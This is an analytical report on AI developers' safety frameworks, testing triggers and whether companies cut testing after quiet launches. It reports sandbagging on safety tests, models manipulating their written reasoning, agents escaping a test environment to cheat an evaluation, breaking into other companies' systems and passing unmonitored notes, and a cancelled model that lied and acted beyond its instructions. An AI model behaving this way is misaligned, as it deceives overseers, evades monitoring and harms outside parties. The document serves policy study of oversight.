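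### When a new model needs full testing

AI developers' safety frameworks use two kinds of rule. The first is a fixed threshold, a dangerous capability such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, which stays the same however capable the previous model was. The second is a comparison with earlier models to see how much has changed. Most frameworks use fixed thresholds to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards, and comparisons to decide whether to run the full tests. Small steps are therefore most likely to escape attention when a company decides that an update is too minor for the full tests.

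| Rules | Fixed threshold | Comparison with earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Dangerous abilities such as significant help with chemical or biological weapons | Extra analysis when a public model is "significantly more capable" than all those already analyzed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" and "Critical" levels of ability in three areas | Minor updates count only after "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" |
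| Google, 2025 | "Critical capability levels" | Extra tests for an exceptional increase over previous models |
| EU code, July 2025 | Risk tiers that each developer defines | Lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its trigger for a full assessment several times. In 2023 it promised one whenever *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and every three months. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", where elicitation means drawing out a model's full abilities.

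The same revision dropped a safety margin. Anthropic had required its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level. It found that it couldn't predict abilities well enough to set such a buffer, and it judged the risk of going without one to be minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale". The belief that progress is continuous thus helped justify a smaller margin, although the company also had a genuine technical reason.

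Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the testing interval with a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and states the risk that remains after safeguards. Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed.

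This comparison limits how far small steps can add up before Anthropic examines them. If Anthropic skips the analysis for three slightly better models, it must still compare the fourth with the last one it analyzed. But an analysis in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests, also counts, so a brief analysis in every card would move the baseline with each release. The regular Risk Reports are the stronger protection because they assess the total risk, not only the change.

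In late 2023 OpenAI planned to run its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead covers any release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. This includes every frontier model, major new agents and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Each covered model goes through automated tests with warning levels set beforehand, and OpenAI's safety advisers can also order work by human experts, which is slower. OpenAI adopted automated tests partly because it was releasing models more often.

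A footnote says that a version adapted from a model below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. This saves effort on minor changes, but someone has to judge that an update is minor before running the tests that could show it isn't. Several minor updates may also add up to a significant increase in ability.

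Google's first framework, in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In February 2025 the company replaced these intervals with a promise to test its most powerful models regularly, and to test any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability over earlier ones. All three companies have moved from counting compute or months to judging how much a model has changed. Judgment can be more sensible than a formula because a small amount of extra training can produce a large improvement, but it also gives a company under production pressure more room to decide that nothing important has changed.

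The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary guide to obeying the EU's AI law, has the most careful rules for comparing models. A developer can treat a model as at least as safe as a reference model only if it foresees no materially different dangers, knows of no change that would raise the risk, and finds that the model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant short tests. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. A model that qualifies can skip outside evaluation, and its developer need not update its report every six months.

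The code therefore gives developers no 10 percent allowance, and they can't compare a model with one that was itself approved only by comparison. Under a similar rule for hip implants, DePuy would have had to show that the ASR XL was no worse than an implant that had passed a full review.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public account of how it meets the code, adds a useful precaution. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the case for release, as Brundage wanted.

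### Marginal risk and rivals' models

*Marginal risk* is the risk a new model adds to what existing models already make possible. If five public models will already explain how to attack a company's network, withholding a sixth that does the same protects very few people. Comparing a model with its rivals is reasonable for a single release, but small increases can build up across companies as each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five companies in turn each release a model that raises the industry's total risk by 10 percent, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the total rises by 61 percent.

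OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them doesn't "meaningfully increase" the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The last condition does more than the others to prevent a race to the bottom. If every developer obeyed it, nobody could undercut the least careful one. But one careless company could still pull the others' safety down to just above its own level. The condition on overall risk is weaker, because changes that are each too small to be meaningful can still add up.

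In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

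If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk (the risk its own model adds), it must describe its rivals' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision and say what it did to warn the public. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must then approve the report. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks, even if they add little to the total. These rules should make the total risk visible, but they don't require the company to stop if it is too high.

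Anthropic's firmest commitments apply in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed theirs, and delay until it does. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor. In other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, a much weaker promise, even though production pressure would be greatest in a close race. Google has likewise written that whether it uses its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

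### What breaks the continuity argument

Lessons from the current model are less useful if the next one can suddenly do something new. thezvi lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and Deep Research as OpenAI systems that each plausibly opened up new kinds of use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the systems of the next few years are likely to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" if development stays on its present path, and calls for extreme caution.

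GPT-6 Astra shows how a fixed threshold can work in such a case. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on September 1. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities".

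The threshold led OpenAI to demand more safeguards, even if the details lagged behind. The company had said in 2025 that it expected to revise its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but in August 2026 it still listed the revision as planned. A comparison with the previous model would probably have flagged Astra too, since such comparisons are best at detecting big jumps. Sudden abilities mainly weaken the claim that the last release teaches developers what they need to know about the next one. The danger in comparing each version with the last is that it can miss slow growth.

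New tools can also change the risk when the model stays the same. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents built on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). Comparing the underlying models would show no difference, though an agent that runs all day can do far more than one that answers a question and stops. OpenAI's framework covers new conditions of use if they make an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable", but OpenAI decides when that has happened. The company also treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it.

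Some of the danger arises before a release. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents took actions well outside their task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pachocki says that the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of other values they had been taught. OpenAI responded by restricting its own research systems and extending its monitoring, which had not covered every training run that used tools. Careful steps between public releases would not have prevented this, because the public wasn't using the agents.

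Harm can also add up across many users even if the model's abilities don't increase. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each month. A month-long trial with 10,000 people would have a 90 percent chance of finding no cases, but with 300 million users the chatbot would harm 3,000 people a month. If the next version halves the rate while the number of users triples, the company can report that the new model is safer even though the number of people harmed rises by half.

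OpenAI's Preparedness Framework isn't designed to catch risk that builds up in small steps between releases. It tracks only severe harms (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) that people would feel immediately or couldn't undo. When OpenAI adopted these criteria, it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported this as dropping mass manipulation from the company's critical risks. OpenAI handles manipulation through usage rules and investigations of misuse. In its newer governance document, it lists harmful manipulation as a risk again but says that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand. Monitoring is a sensible way to find a harm that appears only at scale, provided someone adds up the cases from one version to the next.

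A model that behaves differently when tested undermines both rules that compare it with an earlier model and rules that set a fixed threshold. OpenAI calls one form of this *sandbagging*, in which a model's results on a safety test differ significantly from what it would do in real use. Suppose one version answers 40 percent of a set of dangerous questions correctly, and its successor could answer 60 percent but recognizes the test and answers only 38. The successor would look slightly safer than its predecessor, meet the EU code's condition on scores, and stay under a fixed threshold of 50 percent. OpenAI's remedy is to find a test that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

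Developers can check for such behavior by reading a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. But Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing", partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning and are better at manipulating the reasoning they do write. If that continues, measurements of the difference between two versions will become less reliable as the models become more capable.

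## Whether AI companies cut testing after uneventful launches

To show that uneventful launches have made an AI company complacent, we need evidence that it cut testing or other safeguards after launches that went well, and that the people who decided this gave those launches as a reason. We also need evidence that competition or cost doesn't explain the decision equally well, because a company that tests less to keep up with a rival might do the same after a bad launch.

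A company's reason for testing less is the hardest part to check from outside. Companies write public statements partly to reassure customers and regulators, so a company is unlikely to announce that it tests less because nothing has gone wrong. An explanation that doesn't mention past launches is therefore only weak evidence that they didn't influence the company's managers.

### The argument from three disasters

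In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are already drifting toward failure in the way NASA did. They describe four mechanisms. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success gives false assurance, so people treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Outside oversight weakens as regulators come to cooperate with companies more than they check them.

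Barkett and colleagues use *Challenger* mainly to illustrate the first two mechanisms. Their example of blocked information is Three Mile Island, where operators had handled minor faults with informal workarounds for years, so when a valve stuck open in 1979 they had no accurate picture of what was happening in the reactor. Their example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019 after software pushed the nose down in response to faulty data. During development, Boeing had expanded the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and someone had judged each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

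They argue that AI developers show all four mechanisms at once. Developers race each other while the United States races China. Developers also treat good test scores and quiet launches as evidence of safety, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next model. Safety researchers work apart from the people who decide on releases, and companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety frameworks.

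The claim that AI companies cut testing after uneventful launches matters most here, and it has the least evidence behind it. The source cited for it is a 2021 survey of large AI models, published more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it can't show how companies have reacted to their launches since then. The claim that people urging caution now carry the burden of proof rests mostly on works from 2014 to 2018 about how a race between AI developers might unfold. Those works give reasons to expect complacency, but nobody had observed it when they were written.

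Former OpenAI staff are a more direct source. Barkett and colleagues write that several of them described standards eroding as launches passed without visible problems, but leave the analysis of these accounts to future work. The best-known complaint, Jan Leike's in 2024 that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety, describes commercial pressure rather than complacency.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun" and that AI developers discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although they doubt that awareness is enough while the organizations stay the same. They propose testing whether policy changes follow safety findings or rivals' moves. This test would help to distinguish learning from drift, but not complacency from fear of competitors, because a company that cut its safety margin for either reason would fail it.

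### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023.

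Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states how long outside groups had access to an early version of the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives exact dates for one outside group's tests of an OpenAI model.

| Model | Time for testing | Who was testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | OpenAI's safety testers |
| OpenAI's new models, early 2025 | Days, sometimes less than a week | Staff and outside groups |
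| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | "A number of weeks" | Outside groups, using an early version |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 | 18 days from first access to final report | SecureBio, testing biological risks |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show a steady trend. But the fall from six months to a few days is too large to be explained by differences in counting.

Shorter testing doesn't always mean a smaller safety margin. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said that automated tests had let the company balance speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accelerates AI development*. If software can do in an afternoon what took experts a week, a company can spend less time testing and still learn as much about the model.

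Automation makes tests faster, but that doesn't answer two of the other complaints as well. The first is that OpenAI sometimes tested intermediate versions of a model, which a former technical employee called bad practice. The company replied that these versions were nearly identical to the final ones. The second concerns tests in which a model gets further training on specialist material to find out how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o, on one biological task. OpenAI said that no standard required this kind of test and that it followed best practice.

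The shorter testing came after about two years in which none of OpenAI's launches had caused a disaster, so the timing fits complacency, but the reported reason is competition. City AM describes a race with Google, Meta and xAI, and Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* adds the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap models had begun to match OpenAI's. One tester complained that testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less. None of this suggests that managers cited earlier launches as a reason to test less. The pressure looks more like that at companies that narrowly meet their earnings forecasts, which have more injuries.

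### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI published an unusually frank account the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

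The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Starbuck and Milliken described this problem with making many small changes at once, but here the fault showed up within days because hundreds of millions of people were using the product.

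OpenAI set a warning aside because it wasn't backed by data, much as Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove that cold would make the O-rings fail. The case is weaker evidence of complacency, because OpenAI's confidence came from tests of this update, not from the success of earlier ones, and it didn't remove an existing safeguard. But routine may have played a part. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it didn't announce this one because it expected the changes to be subtle.

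In response to this visible failure, OpenAI promised a larger safety margin. It said it would let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when the metrics looked good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, the clearest case of an AI company loosening a written safety commitment. One stated reason was competition with less careful developers.

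Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to its rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI than the company had hoped. Anthropic had also concluded that a single company probably couldn't achieve the strictest level of security in its framework without help from others, including governments.

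Under Barkett and colleagues' test, the revision counts partly as learning, because the difficulty with the tests is a safety finding, and partly as drift, because Anthropic was also responding to competitors. It doesn't meet the conditions for complacency, because Anthropic didn't justify the change by saying that its launches had gone well. Dropping a promise also doesn't by itself reduce testing, and the same policy introduced the regular Risk Reports.

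Anthropic's removal of its testing buffer in October 2024 comes closer to cutting testing after uneventful launches, because the company justified the smaller margin partly by pointing out that AI progress had been orderly. But its argument did not concern whether its products had caused harm.

### Releases and training that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also made decisions that lost it time or sales. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes two from September 2026, a pause in training and the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's own statements describe the August decisions. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* covers an earlier decision to delay a model whose *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be available for anyone to download.

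| Announced | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The downloadable model | It wanted more time for safety checks | It released the model in August 2025 |
| August 2026 | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks | It needed to secure its training systems and extend its monitoring | Training continued under stricter controls |
| August 2026 | Its largest planned training run | Its safety and security standards for such runs had to rise | It restarted the run on August 28 |
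| August 2026 | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | It couldn't rule out Critical ability in cyberattacks | It released Astra on September 3 |
| September 2026 | Training of its most advanced models | Agents had exceeded their instructions, for example by accessing government websites | It promised to resume only with additional safeguards |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

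OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after tests found that it was better at its job but worse at staying within limits. This is the strongest evidence that AI companies don't always put speed first. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, says the model was expected to be much better at working without help. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it had become more persistent, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it was also more prone to deception than earlier models.

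OpenAI made the decision under some outside pressure. It confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference and a White House meeting about AI, when the public was watching the industry closely. Holding a model back can also be good publicity. But OpenAI gave up a planned product and didn't release another model under the Astra name for seven weeks.

The 2026 pauses and delays followed incidents during testing, so they don't show what the companies would do in a quiet period. OpenAI's delay of its open source model in July 2025 is more useful, although it came only eleven weeks after the GPT-4o withdrawal. A company can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so OpenAI had a good reason to be more careful with this model than with a ChatGPT update. Aidan Clark, who led the project, said that OpenAI's "bar for an open source model is high".

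Staff turnover may also reduce caution if new managers are less aware of the dangers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists several senior safety staff who had recently left OpenAI, including Heidecke, who had defended the faster tests a year earlier. A few weeks later, with Jain in Heidecke's former position, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This is the opposite of what the turnover explanation predicts, though one decision doesn't show that the departures did no harm.

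### Public safeguards and internal ones

OpenAI says it has strengthened its protections against cyber misuse at every launch since February 2026, when it first treated a released model as High capability in cybersecurity. The Hugging Face incident became public months later, in July, so the company was adding public safeguards before it had an alarming failure to respond to. In its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of requests and Astra refused 91.5 percent. But the models were also becoming more dangerous, and if their abilities grow faster than their protections, the safety margin can shrink even though the company adds safeguards at every launch.

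Safeguards inside the companies were weaker during the same months. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation and broke into another company's systems. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months beforehand. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring didn't flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models broke into three companies' systems during its own testing, which lacked the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public models.

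Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company once had strong safeguards around its internal tests and then relaxed them, so this is probably not a case of trimming. Both seem to have built their defenses around the public product and paid less attention to what models could do before release. Such a company could honestly report a series of uneventful launches while problems its launch record didn't cover were growing. The months of unnoticed notes also show that a record can look clean because nobody is detecting the failures.

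### Whether frequent releases make a company careless

OpenAI made five releases in 75 days in 2026, or one about every 19 days. Gangwar reports that it launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, later that month. OpenAI then published safety documents for an update to the two smaller models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, and for GPT-6.1 Terra in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17.

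There are good reasons to think this pace encourages complacency, since each launch that goes well is another chance to conclude that a test was unnecessary. In the earlier illustration of a rocket company that trims its margin after every clean launch, the failure rate doubled about every seven launches. An AI company that did the same with 20 releases a year would double its risk in about four months, while one with two releases a year would take three and a half years. Barkett and colleagues also point out that the leading AI companies are at most a little over a decade old. These companies have no older generation of staff who remember a disaster, and a rival's next model may be only weeks away.

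Frequent releases may also protect a company by helping it find its mistakes sooner. Suppose one launch in 50 causes serious harm, and one in ten has a smaller fault that users notice.

| | 20 launches a year | 2 launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a year with no serious harm | 67% | 96% |
| Chance of at least one smaller fault in a year | 88% | 19% |
| Highest plausible rate of serious harm after a clean year | 14% | 78% |

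The last row is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The company that releases more often will probably have an embarrassing failure every year that keeps it alert. A year without failures would also give it much better evidence that its failure rate is low, provided the launches are similar enough to count together. For the other company, a clean year is almost no evidence of a low failure rate, though its managers may find it just as reassuring.

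Small failures help more when they resemble the large ones. OpenAI began testing for flattery after it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, but that failure didn't lead the company to monitor agents in its internal tests, and fifteen months later those agents broke into Hugging Face. Airlines similarly learned only from near misses that looked dangerous. A quick withdrawal may even reassure people that any mistake is reversible. A company can roll back a ChatGPT update, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded or undo a cyberattack.

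OpenAI also gives access in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company first opened the model to a limited set of organizations, then to paying users over the following days. A few days are enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Barkett and colleagues would want a company to show that a model is safe before each new stage. If the rollout continues unless someone proves danger, anyone who objects faces the same burden of proof as Thiokol's engineers did.

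Outside testers can report findings within days, as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show. The nonprofit received the model on October 26 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biological requests and runs separate filters to block them. SecureBio asked a version without the filters to help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. It refused only 2.1 percent of these requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. By November 6, OpenAI had supplied a new version that refused every request, and it released the model on November 17.

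With the filters on, the model had blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users would not have noticed that the other layer of protection had nearly disappeared. Nothing in SecureBio's account suggests that anyone decided to remove it. A company that relied on its record of uneventful launches could have lost this margin without knowing. SecureBio found the loss by running the same test on each new model and comparing the results.

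Outside testers don't see every model, though. Google's external program concentrated on its most capable models with the largest jumps in ability, and at the time of *Gemini 2.5* it hadn't tested the cheaper Flash models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the testers worked on an early version rather than the one Google released to everyone. Focusing on the biggest changes is a sensible use of limited testers, but it means that a company with many minor releases can release most of them without an outside check.

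Releasing models less often doesn't remove the danger either, because a company can use a model every day without releasing it to the public. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". The incidents of 2026 began during this period of internal use, which a slower release schedule would lengthen.

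On this evidence, frequent release probably makes companies more alert to common, reversible faults but does little to protect them against rare, severe ones. Outside scrutiny could fill some of that gap, but at present companies largely decide how much of it to allow. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Jackson argues the same. Caution that rests on managers' judgment may fade as they forget the last incident.

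### Records that would settle the question

The most useful record would be the number of days of testing before each release, over several years and at several companies. Days alone would mislead, because they also fall when a company releases models more often. A safety team that spends all its time on upcoming models has about 90 days for each one if the company releases quarterly, and about 19 days at OpenAI's recent pace. That is a drop of nearly four-fifths, even if nobody has become more confident. Researchers would therefore also need to know the staff hours, the number of automated tests, the size of the change from the previous model, and whether testers had the final version.

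The different explanations then predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Complacency | Testing shrinks after a run of clean launches, even when rivals are quiet |
| Competition | Testing shrinks when a rival has just released a model or is about to |
| Better methods | Testing takes less time but finds as many faults |
| Learning that a risk is low | Companies drop particular tests that have repeatedly found nothing, and explain why |

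Researchers would need data on many releases to detect whether testing gets shorter after clean launches. Suppose testing time varies between releases with a standard deviation of five days, and a run of clean launches shortens it by three days. Researchers would need about 44 releases after clean runs and 44 others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At OpenAI's recent pace, one company would take more than four and a half years to make that many releases. Five companies releasing as often could supply the data in about eleven months if they kept their records in the same way.

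Outside testers could start this record without waiting for the companies. SecureBio published the dates when it received the model, reported its findings and saw a corrected version. If every outside group did this for every model, anyone could see whether the time for outside testing shrank during quiet periods.

To learn what managers were thinking, investigators would need the internal messages in which someone proposed dropping a test and someone else agreed, because dates wouldn't show it. Barkett and colleagues recommend an independent body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which publishes its findings in full, and an anonymous incident reporting system like the one airline crews use. The reporting system would be especially valuable in a quiet period, because without reports of near misses a company might think its record was clean.
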